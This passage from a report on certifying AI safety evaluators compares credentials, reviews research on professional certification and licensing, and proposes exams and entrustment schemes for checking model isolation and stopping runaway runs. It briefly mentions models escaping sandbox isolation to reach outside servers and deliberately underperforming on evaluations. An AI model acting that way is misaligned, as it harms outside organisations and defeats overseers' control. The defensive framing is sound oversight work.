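| CertifAIEd (IEEE) | Accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias | A course and an exam | One year's experience of using AI at work | Every three years |
| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | Securing AI systems (40%), AI-assisted security (24%), governance (19%), basic concepts (17%) | Up to 60 multiple-choice and performance-based questions in an hour | None, but CompTIA recommends several years in IT and security | Every three years |
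| Course certificate (BlueDot) | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and AI control | No exam listed; 30 hours of reading, writing and discussion | An accepted application and a basic idea of how language models are trained | None listed |

None of these credentials, as the issuers describe them, requires candidates to test a frontier model. The exams mostly test knowledge, the lowest level of Miller's pyramid. One of IAPP's sample questions is about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, and the correct answer is to understand a system's potential benefits and harms. Someone who has never carried out an assessment could answer it, though a real exam may well be harder.

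The exceptions are CompTIA's performance-based questions and an older IEEE scheme for assessors, who check other people's AI systems. After passing an exam, a candidate for assessor had to write a case for her own competence. A panel scored the case before her interview. IEEE now offers a hands-on master class between its professional certification and its credential for lead assessors.

Certification holders rarely have to show that their skills are still current when they renew. According to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, auditors renew the AAIA through continuing education and don't retake the exam. *CompTIA SecAI+ (SECAI)*, a page from the training company Fast Lane, lists that certification as valid for three years, and CompTIA expects to retire the current exam about three years after its launch. The AIGP handbook from IAPP (2023) requires 20 education credits every two years, although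 the newer study guide describes the requirement as annual. Holders can earn a credit by reading 40 pages about AI, up to five credits per term. They can also earn credits for taking part in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), but nobody has to judge how well they did it.

The labels also don't always fit the distinction between certificates and certifications. IEEE calls its credential a certification and limits it to three years, but every candidate must take and pay for a preparation course, as candidates for an assessment-based certificate do. BlueDot Impact calls its documents course completion certificates. Its earlier AI Alignment Course gave them to people who submitted a project, which employers could read. Several of the leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background for some jobs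 at their organisations, but not for technical research.

### Two credentials and the evaluator's work

ISACA's AAIA and CompTIA's SecAI+ come closest to parts of the evaluator's job. The table compares what their issuers list with her three competencies.

| The evaluator's competency | AAIA | SecAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying isolation | Evaluating an organisation's suppliers, access rules and configuration management | Securing the environments in which AI systems run |
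| Reading trajectories | Testing techniques and evidence collection in general | Using AI tools to spot anomalies and threats |
| Stopping and reporting | Evaluating an organisation's incident management programme | Using AI tools to speed up incident response |

Of the AAIA's 23 supporting tasks, 21 begin with "evaluate", and the auditor mostly evaluates policies, programmes or controls. Knowing how to assess an incident programme is useful to someone who checks a lab's procedures, but much less useful to the person who has to decide whether a model has just reached somebody else's server.

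SecAI+ comes closer to covering isolation, since someone who can secure a cloud environment probably knows many of the ways a connection can stay open. But it mainly covers defending AI systems against attackers, and an evaluator also has to protect the outside world from the system. The published objectives don't include getting a model to show everything it can do, or noticing when it deliberately underperforms.

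Neither SecAI+ nor the AAIA tests an evaluator's attitude. AAIA holders agree to a code of ethics, and ISACA can revoke the certification of anyone who breaks it. This may make a few people more careful, but it doesn't show whether an evaluator would postpone a run when her manager is impatient. A lab could reasonably accept SecAI+ as evidence of basic security knowledge and the AAIA as evidence of basic audit knowledge, and then test everything else itself.

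### Whether certified people do better work

Medicine has some of the best evidence on certification, because hospitals record what happens to patients. American doctors need a state licence to practise. Certification by a specialty board is voluntary, although many hospitals and insurers require it. *Specialty Board Certification and Clinical Outcomes* (Sharp et al., 2002) reviewed 13 papers containing 33 findings. Certified doctors did better in 16 findings and worse in 3, and the other 14 showed no significant difference.

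One of the more favourable studies is *Certifying Examination Performance and Patient Outcomes Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Norcini, Lipner and Kimball, 2002). It found that heart attack patients in Pennsylvania were 19 percent less likely to die if a certified doctor treated them, after adjusting for how ill they were. The difference is large, but the study doesn't show that certification caused it. There may be a selection effect, because doctors who choose to take a hard exam and pass it may have been better doctors already.

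A certification can be useful even if it only selects people. Gray and colleagues (2024) studied newly trained hospital doctors in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8 percent less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The ratings that supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of training did not predict patient outcomes. This suggests that observed work is not always a better measure than a written test, and that a good knowledge exam deserves some weight. However, several of the researchers worked for the board that sets the exam.

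To find out whether the credential itself improves work, researchers need two groups that differ in little but the credential. The American Board of Internal Medicine accidentally created such groups when it let doctors certified before 1990 keep their certification for life but required later ones to renew it every ten years. In a 2014 study, Gray and colleagues compared doctors certified in 1989 with doctors certified in 1991, before and after the later group's first renewal was due. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented changed by about the same amount in both groups. Costs rose by $167 less per patient, or about 2.5 percent, for patients of the doctors who had to renew.

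Hayes and colleagues made a similar comparison that year among 105 doctors at four hospitals for American veterans and found no difference on any of ten measures of care. Both studies suggest that making experienced doctors renew their certification had little effect on patients, although 105 doctors are too few to rule out a small benefit.

Evidence from schools distinguishes more directly between selecting better people and improving them. American teachers can apply for an advanced certification from the National Board for Professional Teaching Standards, which judges videos of their lessons as well as written answers. *Can Teacher Quality Be Effectively Assessed?* (Goldhaber and Anthony, 2007) used pupils' test results in North Carolina and found that the board generally picked out the more effective applicants, but found no sign that going through the process had made anyone a better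 teacher.

The case for certification in AI safety therefore depends on what it is meant to achieve. A regulator choosing between two auditors only needs a credential that identifies the better one. A government that wants to make auditors more competent overall can't assume that certifying them will do so, and paying for their training may work better.

### What licensing does to quality, wages and entry

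Economists have studied licensing far more than certification. Licensing is a much stronger measure, but a voluntary credential can become compulsory if enough employers or lawmakers demand it. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Kleiner and Krueger found from a national survey that about 29 percent of American workers needed a licence. These workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. Government certification had a much smaller association with pay. Selection may again explain part of the 18 percent, since people who get a licence may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

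Comparing states avoids some of that problem, because the same occupation often needs a licence in one state and not in another. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared workers on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, found that licensing raised wages and reduced employment. They estimated that the higher value consumers placed on licensed work offset only about 80 percent of the increase in prices.

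The effects on quality vary. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Kleiner and Kudrle compared dental examinations of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter or looser rules for dentists. Recruits from the strict states had no healthier teeth, although dentistry cost more there. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato and colleagues studied a website where people hire tradesmen. Customers considered prices and reviews but hardly considered whether the site had verified a tradesman's licence, and they weren't more satisfied in states with stricter rules.

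Midwifery is a counterexample. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times in the early twentieth century, and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. A likely reason is that doctors already knew basic hygiene saved lives and some midwives weren't practising it, so even a simple requirement could help. The dentists in Kleiner and Kudrle's study already had to be licensed in every state, so there were fewer problems for stricter rules to fix.

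Most of these occupations are unlike AI safety, and none of the studies covers a field where the work changes every year. But the number of people who leave licensed occupations or never enter them is a reason to worry about licensing evaluators now, when labs already struggle to find them. The evidence on midwives suggests that a compulsory standard is most useful for a few well-understood precautions that some people skip.

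### The case against certifying now

An exam needs right answers, and AI safety researchers disagree about what many of them are. An exam written in August 2026 might have marked candidates down for calling the incidents at Anthropic alignment failures, but in September Anthropic itself dropped the view that they were not. If every new evaluator has to learn one school's answers, people will take longer to notice mistakes in those answers.

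Examiners can avoid much of this by testing tasks instead of theories. A candidate can find an open network connection whatever she believes about alignment. Examiners can also revise the exam often. When IAPP first released the AIGP's content, it planned to review it every six months. ISACA instead concentrates on core knowledge that it expects to remain relevant. None of these approaches removes the problem, because choosing what to test reflects a view about which dangers are important.

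A second worry is that certification will shut out people with unusual backgrounds. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* limits the exam to holders of certain credentials. A longer list in ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* includes accounting qualifications from Nigeria, Hong Kong and New Zealand, but none in machine learning. Ben, the strongest member of the example team at verifying isolation, couldn't become an AAIA without first qualifying in audit or accounting, while an accountant with an IT audit role could do so without ever having seen a trajectory. ISACA's *How to get AAISM certified* has a similar rule for security managers.

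Prerequisites for certification may exclude good people for very little gain. In *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (2008), Kane, Rockoff and Staiger found that certified and uncertified teachers in New York City got nearly the same results, while teachers within each group differed widely. But certification doesn't require prerequisites, and the AIGP has none. An open exam could help someone whom every fellowship has turned down. In *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing*, Blair and Chung found smaller racial and gender wage gaps among licensed workers, apparently because employers relied less on race and sex when they had a licence to go by. Whether a credential helps or excludes outsiders therefore depends heavily on its entry requirements and price.

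People will also study for the test. ISACA sells a database of more than 200 practice questions and allows four attempts at the AAIA within a year. If a weak candidate has a 30 percent chance each time and learns nothing in between, her chance of passing at least once is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

Some preparation is harmless or even useful, since people learn while they revise, and the hospital study suggests that exam scores can still predict good work. But McClelland's work samples are a better way to deal with preparation. An evaluator who spends a month learning to find connections that an examiner has hidden will be better at her work afterwards, as long as the examiner keeps changing where the connections are.

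False assurance is harder to prevent. If a lab reports that all its evaluators are certified, officials might wrongly conclude that its tests are sound. Certified staff at Anthropic and Irregular could still have left the internet connection open if each group thought the other was responsible for checking it. Reassured officials might also ask fewer questions about staffing, contracts and monitoring.

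An issuer can reduce this risk by naming the task, the date and the conditions, as in "verified the isolation of three unfamiliar environments, June 2026". That wording would make it harder to present the certificate as proof that a whole evaluation was sound. But busy readers will shorten it to "certified", so the objection still partly applies even to a well-designed scheme.

The remaining objection is that certification mainly serves the people who sell it. ISACA's candidate guide tells applicants that its certifications boost their earning potential, and one route into its AAIA certification is through CISA, another ISACA credential. IEEE charges non-members $649 for the certification and exam and another $799 for self-study. Even BlueDot, whose courses are free, benefits when employers value those courses. All three organisations have a reason to want more jobs to require their credentials.

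An exam can be good even if the certifier has a financial interest in it, and good exams need funding. IAPP has separate groups of experts develop its exam and its training, which helps, although it earns money from both. A certifier would do better to sell no courses, publish its pass rates, and let people who rely on the certificates help run it. Employers have interests too. A lab that assesses its own evaluators may prefer a standard that all of them already meet.

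These objections are strongest against a broad multiple-choice exam for "AI safety professionals". Its writers would have to settle disputed questions, and a pass could reassure people about work the exam never tested. The objections are much weaker against a narrow practical test that anyone may take.

### A rule for deciding

Whether to certify individuals should depend on how stable the task is, how far experts agree on what good performance is, how much harm mistakes could cause, and how many candidates there are. Stability and agreement come first, because certifying people for dangerous work doesn't make it safer if nobody knows how to judge that work.

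If an exam takes a year to build and the certificate lasts two years, the task it tests should stay recognisable for at least three. To check whether experts agree on what counts as a pass, an organiser could ask several of them to watch the same ten recorded performances and decide separately who should pass. If they disagree about more than one or two performances, they need to work on the standard before anyone sits an exam.

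Certification is then worth considering if mistakes can seriously hurt people who have no way of checking the work. If mistakes only hurt the employer, the employer's own assessment is enough. The fee also depends on the number of candidates. If a practical exam costs 300,000 dollars to build and keep up to date for three years, sixty candidates would each pay 5,000 dollars, while a thousand would each pay 300. If there are few candidates and mistakes could be severe, labs or governments can pay for the exam, or several labs can share the exercises and assess each other's staff without a formal credential.

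| Work | Stable? | Do experts agree? | Harm from mistakes | Candidates | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researchers: original research | No | Often not | Usually slow, and colleagues can check | Thousands | Don't certify |
| Lab evaluators: verifying isolation, stopping and reporting | Mostly | Probably | Severe and fast | Hundreds | Certify after a trial |
| Lab evaluators: bringing out capabilities | No | Partly | Severe | Hundreds | Assess within the lab |
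| Outside auditors: checking evidence and reporting problems | Mostly | Probably | Severe, and outsiders rely on them | Few so far | Certify, with help to pay for it |
| Outside auditors: judging whether a model is safe enough | No | No | Severe | Few so far | Get a second opinion |

The entries are judgements, and the numbers of candidates are guesses. If the twelve developers that METR counted as having safety policies each employed twenty evaluators, there would be 240 evaluators, enough to support a modest exam but too few to make it cheap.

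The number of candidates is the only factor in favour of certifying researchers. Many fellowship graduates would pay for a credential that impressed employers. But a standard for original research would have to define research taste, and a mistake in the standard could steer a whole cohort towards the same few questions. Graduates would benefit more from publishing their work, which the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours strongly recommended.

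The case for certifying evaluators rests on tasks where a short, clear precaution can prevent serious harm, as it did for the midwives. To be certified, a candidate could check three unfamiliar environments for hidden connections and then deal with a simulated run that leaves its permitted scope. It would be premature to certify her ability to bring out everything a model can do, because the methods change with the models and nobody can be sure what a test has missed. A lab should keep assessing that ability itself and say so when it reports that she is certified.

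If money is short, outside auditors should be certified first, because the people who rely on them can't see their work and the labs may be paying for it. Much of what they do, such as tracing a claim back to the original logs or refusing to sign without access, resembles ordinary auditing, which already has standards. The AAIA could supply part of the knowledge test if ISACA opened it to people without an audit credential. A practical exercise would have to test whether a candidate notices that a lab has left out the runs in which its model succeeded, and whether she still reports the omission after the client objects.

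## Setting a passing standard and running a certification

Two evaluator tasks seem ready for certification: verifying that a model is isolated, and stopping and reporting a run that has gone wrong. To certify evaluators in these tasks, a certifier has to build an exam, decide what counts as a pass, and deal with the people who only just fail.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people, in any occupation. *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from Ireland's accreditation board, INAB, gives welding and installing gas appliances as examples. The standard sets rules for certifiers but doesn't define what a good welder can do. A certifier can ask an accreditation body to check that it follows the rules.

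ISO (2026) published the third edition of ISO/IEC 17024 in March, and its main addition is a set of rules on using AI in certification. Accredited certifiers have until 27 March 2029 to switch to it, according to the *ISO/IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026) of IAS, an American accreditation body. The requirements below come from the draft (ISO, 2025), so the final wording may differ in places.

Under the draft, a certifier needs a written scheme for each certification that states what the certified person can do, what competence that takes, how examiners will assess it, and what would lead the certifier to suspend or withdraw the certificate. The scheme must be based on a job analysis. Experts and the groups it affects must help develop it, and no one group may dominate. For evaluators, those groups would include the labs, governments and companies whose systems a model might attack. The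 certifier also can't restrict access through undue financial conditions, a rule that could be hard to follow when only a few dozen candidates share the cost of a practical exam.

The draft treats selling both training and certification as a threat to impartiality, but allows it under certain conditions. The certifier can't suggest that taking its own course makes the exam easier or cheaper. It also can't require that course if an equivalent one exists elsewhere. The person who decides whether to certify a candidate must not have trained or examined them.

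According to IAS (2017), the 2012 edition barred examiners from examining candidates they had trained. The 2025 draft allows this if the certifier can show that it controls the conflict of interest. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, a presentation for another accreditation body, calls the new approach "evidence-based, not rule-based". The change would help in AI safety, where most people qualified to examine evaluators have probably trained some of them. It also makes favouritism easier, so a certifier should use the exception only when it can't find anyone else, and should have a second examiner mark a recording of the exam.

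### From the job analysis to the exam

The certifier first restricts the certificate's scope. This certificate covers checking isolation and handling a run that exceeds its limits, and it explicitly excludes bringing out a model's capabilities.

The next step is to write a test blueprint, a plan that divides the exam among the tasks in the job analysis. Without one, examiners tend to test whatever is easiest to write questions about. Three of the four tasks in this blueprint are about isolation because evaluators check isolation before every run but rarely have to stop a run.

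| Exam task | Competency | What the candidate must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open firewall | Verifying isolation | Find a connection that a wrong setting has left open |
| 2. Supplier's equipment | Verifying isolation | Find a connection through a machine that another company controls |
| 3. Sound environment | Verifying isolation | Establish that the environment matches the test plan, and start the run |
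| 4. Run out of scope | Stopping and reporting | Notice that the model has reached an outside system, stop it, preserve the records and report |

The third task catches people who would reject every environment just to be on the safe side. Each task needs a marking sheet precise enough for two examiners to reach the same result. It also needs several versions, each with the fault in a different place.

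The certifier then pilots the tasks on experienced evaluators and on newcomers. If the experienced evaluators fail a task as often as the newcomers do, the task is probably testing something other than competence, such as the ability to guess what an unclear instruction means. Two examiners should also mark the recordings separately and compare their marks to find where the marking sheet needs work.

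### The Angoff method

The cut score is the lowest score that counts as a pass. Certifiers often set it using a method named after the American psychologist William Angoff. A panel of judges imagines a candidate who is just competent enough to deserve a pass. Each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would succeed at each task. The certifier averages the estimates for each task and adds up the averages to get the cut score.

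| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open firewall | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Supplier's equipment | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sound environment | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Run out of scope | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

$$0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.6, \qquad \frac{2.6}{4} = 65\%$$

If examiners mark each task as done or not done, a candidate must complete three of the four to meet the 2.6 standard. She could then pass by handling the three environments well, even if she fails to stop the runaway model. The certifier should therefore make that fourth task compulsory, whatever her total.

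The method depends on the judges imagining the same borderline candidate. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that judges may have very different ideas of who that is. A short written description of the candidate helps, such as "She checks a familiar environment reliably, but needs most of the time allowed for an unfamiliar one."

Judges can differ widely even after training. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten lecturers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates judged a 120-question exam. They had two hours of training and saw the students' previous grades. The most lenient lecturer would have set the cut score at 59 percent and the strictest at 81 percent. The lecturers' estimates correlated only .44 with the share of students who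 got each question right.

*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* makes a deeper objection to the method, arguing that it is practically impossible to estimate the chance that a minimally acceptable person would answer a question correctly, and that setting a cut score is a matter of policy. That seems right, since nobody can look up how competent an evaluator has to be. The judges' estimates are still useful because the panel has to state what it expects on each task, and the certifier can compare those expectations with the pilot results.

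### Measurement error and borderline candidates

The same person would get a slightly different score on another day or with another set of tasks. Suppose the certifier runs a longer version of the exam, marked out of 100, with a cut score of 65. If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the exam has a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement is

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - r} = 10 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.84} = 4 \text{ points}$$

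Suppose an exam has a passing score of 65 and a standard error of measurement of 4 points, which is the typical gap between a person's score and the average she would get over many such exams. The exam can't reliably distinguish a candidate who scores 67 from one who scores 63, although the first passes and the second fails. The difference between two people's scores has a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, which is more than the 4 points between these candidates. Someone whose long-run average is 67 would fail about 31 percent of the time, and someone whose average is 63 would pass about 31 percent of the time.

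The four-task exam would be even less reliable. If a single task has a reliability of .3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .63 for four tasks, and the exam would need about twelve tasks to reach .84. Twelve one-hour tasks would take a candidate two days.

A certifier can raise or lower the cut score to allow for this error, depending on which mistake is worse. Kassab and colleagues lowered theirs by one standard error, from 69.1 to 64.7 percent, which gave students the benefit of the doubt. This is reasonable for second-year medical students, who have years of exams and supervision ahead of them.

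If a certifier wrongly passes an evaluator, she may miss an open connection, and a model may attack a company that had no part in the test. If it wrongly fails her, she loses time and perhaps a job, and her lab has one fewer person to share the night shifts. The second mistake is easier to correct because she can take the exam again. Let C_pass be the cost of wrongly passing someone and C_fail the cost of wrongly failing someone. Passing her is the better choice when

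$$P(\text{competent}) > \frac{C_{\text{pass}}}{C_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{fail}}}$$

If wrongly passing a candidate is four times as bad as wrongly failing her, the certifier should be at least 80 percent sure that she is competent before passing her. With a standard error of 4 points and no other evidence, it should require a score of about 68.4 instead of 65. The ratio depends on her working conditions. If a colleague will check her work for the first few months, wrongly passing her is much less dangerous, and the extra three points may not be worth requiring.

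Collecting more evidence on borderline candidates is better than moving the passing score, which creates a new group of people just below it. All candidates within one standard error of the passing score, from 61 to 69, could do two further tasks, and the examiners would add the results to their totals. The certifier has to announce this rule beforehand and apply it to people just above the passing score as well, or it becomes a second chance for those just below.

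### Appeals and expiry

Some candidates will dispute the result, perhaps because the test environment crashed halfway through. The ISO draft requires the certifier to publish how it handles appeals. People who took no part in the original decision must decide the appeal, or at least review and approve the outcome, and the certifier can't treat the candidate worse for having appealed. It must also keep records good enough to reconstruct the decision. For a practical exam, this means keeping the logs and a recording of each session. If the environment broke, a sensible remedy is a free second attempt with a new version of the exam, because nobody can know how the candidate would have done.

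Each certificate must state its scope and expiry date. How long it should last depends on how quickly the work changes. Under the draft, a holder can't renew a certificate just by signing a statement that she is still competent. The certifier also needs a procedure for suspending or withdrawing a certificate before it expires, and an enforceable agreement that the holder will stop using it after suspension or withdrawal.

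### Why exams work badly in a small field

These procedures suit occupations with thousands of candidates, settled answers and a large stock of questions. Evaluators have few of these advantages.

The first problem is a shortage of judges. *Standard setting* notes that recommendations for the size of an Angoff panel range from five to thirty people, with no clear consensus. *Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) simulated 4,900 panels and found that about 15 judges with mixed expertise were usually enough, but for exams with ten or fewer items, precision kept improving up to about thirty judges. If there are only 240 evaluators, a panel of thirty would include one in eight of them. Those judges can't take the exam because they have seen the tasks, and neither can the people who took part in the pilot.

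A small panel with a short exam gives a very uncertain cut score. In the medical school study, ten judges and 120 questions produced a cut score with an error of about 2.3 points. With the same amount of disagreement, the same formula gives an error of about 5 points for four judges and four tasks, excluding any error in the candidates' own scores. Evaluators may well disagree more than the biochemistry lecturers did, which would make the error larger.

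When judges are scarce, a certifier could use an AI model to find tasks that the human judges should discuss again, but it would be unwise to let a model set the standard for the people who test it. Kassab and colleagues also gave the exam to five language models. The models' average cut score was within 0.2 points of the lecturers' and gave each of the 73 students the same result as the lecturers' score did. But the models had the same grades to work from as the lecturers and, as the researchers point out, may agree with each other because they learned from similar data. The ISO draft also requires human oversight and validation by experts.

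Leaks are a bigger problem in a field where people know each other. Suppose each candidate has a 5 percent chance of describing the tasks to a friend, in spite of having signed a confidentiality agreement. After twenty candidates, the chance that somebody has talked is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Using several versions of each task makes a leak less useful, but it also means that few candidates take each version. With sixty candidates and six versions, ten people take each. If six of ten pass one version and eight of ten pass another, the difference is no bigger than its standard error. The certifier can't tell whether the first version was harder or its candidates were weaker.

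A narrow exam may still be worth running on these terms, as long as the certifier doesn't overstate the exam's precision. But a lab or group of labs has at least four other ways to decide whom to trust with the work.

### Entrustable professional activities

Medical schools have a similar problem with trainee doctors, who have to treat patients before anyone can be sure they are good at it. Many programmes now use entrustable professional activities, which are pieces of work, such as managing patients with cataract, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown she can do them. A competency, by contrast, describes the trainee.

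In *How can Entrustable Professional Activities serve the quality of health care provision*, Olle ten Cate (2022) compares entrusting someone with professional work to sending a child to buy milk. The child has to cycle, watch the traffic, find the shop and pay. Her parents could test each of these abilities separately, but they still have to decide whether to let her go.

The usual scale has five levels of supervision:

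1. The trainee may watch.
2. She may do the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. She may do it with a supervisor who is elsewhere but quickly available.
4. She may do it without supervision, apart from general oversight.
5. She may supervise others.

Some programmes divide the levels further. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, an account of training for radiation technologists in Taiwan, splits level 3 by whether the supervisor checks everything, the key points, or the key points only if needed.

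Supervisors make small decisions of this kind every day, for instance when they leave the room during an examination. Each decision applies only to the case at hand. Lasting permission is more serious, so ten Cate wants a committee to grant it based on many observations by different people. The committee should also consider whether the trainee is honest about her limits and could cope with unfamiliar situations.

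This is better than a single certificate because the permission covers one activity and can lapse if the person stops doing the work. A general qualification can cover activities that its holder is not ready to do alone. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* shows that, at the end of their training, 98 percent of paediatricians were ready to care for newborns unsupervised, but only 53 percent were ready to treat behavioural and mental health problems.

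The weak point is the supervisors' judgement. According to *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, there is no gold standard for when to entrust a task, and the levels are hard to distinguish. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* adds that everyday entrustment decisions are often implicit and driven by the needs of the service. A lab short of evaluators before a launch would face the same pressure. In the study of newly trained hospital doctors, exam scores predicted patients' survival but supervisors' ratings did not. A committee that relies only on supervisors' opinions could easily do worse than an exam, so it should also see the results of tests with planted faults.

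### The nuclear operator's licence

Nuclear power has a stricter solution. In the United States, only operators licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and trainees under their direction, may operate the controls of a commercial reactor. The licensing exam has a written part and an operating test, which consists of a simulator part and a walk-through.

The written part has 75 multiple-choice questions for reactor operators and another 25 for senior operators, who direct the others. The usual pass mark is 80 percent. In the simulator, a replica of the control room, candidates work as a crew while examiners introduce faults such as a failed pump or a leak. The examiners grade each person separately so that a weak candidate can't pass because the rest of the crew did well. In the walk-through, each candidate carries out tasks one at a time. If a task involves equipment that nobody can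 safely touch while the plant is running, the candidate stands in front of it and explains each step. Candidates must pass every part, so a high written score can't make up for poor control of the reactor.

This system tests small groups, often about a dozen candidates or fewer, because each exam is for one plant. The plant's owner may write the exam under the Commission's rules, but the Commission must approve it, and its own examiners run the operating test. People who have seen the exam sign an agreement not to train the candidates who will take it. The licence is valid only for the named plant. An operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must spend at least 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before taking the controls alone again.

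An evaluator's exam could copy the three parts: questions on how connections arise, a simulated run that leaves its scope, and a walk-through of one environment. The conditions would be harder to copy. Reactors change slowly and have written procedures for most emergencies, and the Commission can take people off the job. An evaluator's test environment may be new every month, and no regulator has examiners who know how it works.

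### Portfolios and accredited organisations

A panel can also judge work that the evaluator has already done. She submits plans, logs and reports from, say, five evaluations, along with an account of a mistake she made. Three experts read them and question her for an hour. This method assesses real work and has no exam questions that could leak.

Candidates will submit their best work, so the panel should ask each one for a list of everything she did in the past year and choose the five pieces itself. The panel also has to find out who did what, since colleagues or an AI model may have written half of a report. The interview is the best check on this, because someone who did the work can explain why she didn't try the obvious alternative. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. A lab may refuse to show its logs to people from other labs, and heavy editing can hide the judgement the panel wants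 to see. A portfolio also gives little evidence of how a candidate handles emergencies unless she has faced one.

The other approach is to accredit the organisation. PJLA, the accreditation body Anastasopoulos works for, accredits testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 and inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate its methods, define the competence needed for each job, and authorise named people for particular tasks. Assessors visit, read the records and watch staff at work. Laboratories also compare their results, often by testing identical samples. Frontier labs could compare theirs using a test environment. An organiser would send each lab a copy with the same hidden connections and count how many each lab found.

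Accrediting teams suits a field with a dozen employers and a few hundred specialists, because an accreditor has to assess only a dozen teams. It can also reveal failings that no individual exam would, such as a contract that leaves nobody responsible for checking the isolation. But it provides little evidence of any one person's competence, since a careless evaluator can work for years in a well-run team. Good evaluators also can't take the accreditation with them when they leave. Validating a method is also difficult when nobody knows what a model can really do. For now, accreditation seems more realistic for isolation, monitoring and record-keeping than for the conclusions in an evaluation report.

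### An entrustment scheme for the evaluator

A lab can introduce entrustment without waiting for an outside certifier or accreditor. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, a guide for medical educators, recommends describing each activity in eight parts. The title should be short, describe the work and say nothing about how good the person is. For the evaluator, the description might look like this:

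| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Running isolated cyber evaluations |
| Specification and limitations | Includes verifying isolation, starting and watching the run, stopping it if necessary, and reporting problems. Excludes tests with deliberate internet access and unfamiliar types of environment. |
| Risks in case of failure | The model attacks an outside organisation, or a faulty result reaches the people deciding on a release. |
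| Competencies | Verifying isolation, reading trajectories, stopping and reporting |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Those in the three competency statements, plus six environments checked under supervision, two of them a supplier's |
| Evidence | Eight planted connections, one staged incident, ten of her run records, and accounts from three colleagues |
| Supervision | Level 2 at first, level 3 once her supervisor has seen three sound checks, level 4 by decision of the committee |
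| Expiry if not practised | After three months without running an evaluation |

An evaluator who typically finds 70 percent of planted connections has a 17 percent chance of finding all of them when there are five, but only a 6 percent chance when there are eight. A very good evaluator who finds 95 percent would still miss at least one of the eight about a third of the time. The committee should therefore plant four more if an evaluator misses one, and send her back to training if she misses several.

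In the staged incident, a run appears to reach somebody else's server late in the evening. The candidate has to meet the stopping and reporting standard while a colleague plays a manager who wants the results by morning. The committee chooses the ten run records itself so that she can't leave out records from a bad week.

A committee of three decides whether a candidate reaches level 4: a senior evaluator who didn't train her, a security engineer from outside the evaluation team, and an evaluator from another lab or an institute. Her trainer gives evidence but has no vote, and neither does anyone responsible for the launch. All three must agree. If one objects, she stays at level 3 and the committee tells her in writing what further evidence it needs. She can appeal to the executive responsible for monitoring risk, who appoints two people from outside the committee to review the decision.

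Elif, who was at level 1 for this work in the example team, would start with a supervisor beside her. After three satisfactory checks, she could work alone during the day, with Ben in the building to look over her key results. She wouldn't work alone at night until she reached level 4.

Any senior evaluator can suspend the permission immediately, but only the committee can withdraw it. The grounds for withdrawal are starting a run without verified isolation, continuing a run after a credible sign that it has left its scope, or hiding or altering a record. The committee should hear the permission holder's account before deciding, because a broken tool may have caused a missing check.

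Missing a connection in ordinary work, by contrast, puts her back to level 3 while someone repeats the checks on her recent runs. She returns to level 4 after finding four planted connections. If her permission lapses because she hasn't run an evaluation for three months, two supervised runs restore it. A new type of environment also requires two supervised runs, but doesn't affect her permission for the old types. Her permission should never be withdrawn because she promptly reported her own mistake.

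The lab should record the date of every decision and the evidence for it. If it grants most of its level 4 permissions in the two weeks before a launch, the committee is probably approving people to fill shifts, and the member from outside the lab should be free to tell the board.

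## Showing regulators and auditors that staff are qualified

An entrustment committee can convince a lab that Elif is ready to run a cyber evaluation at night, but a regulator who has never met Elif or the committee needs evidence from another source. Several recent laws and codes deal with such evidence. Most concern outside auditors, who check whether a lab follows the law and its own safety policy, but the EU's Code of Practice also covers the people who test the models, including the lab's own staff.

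### Evaluation teams under the EU Code of Practice

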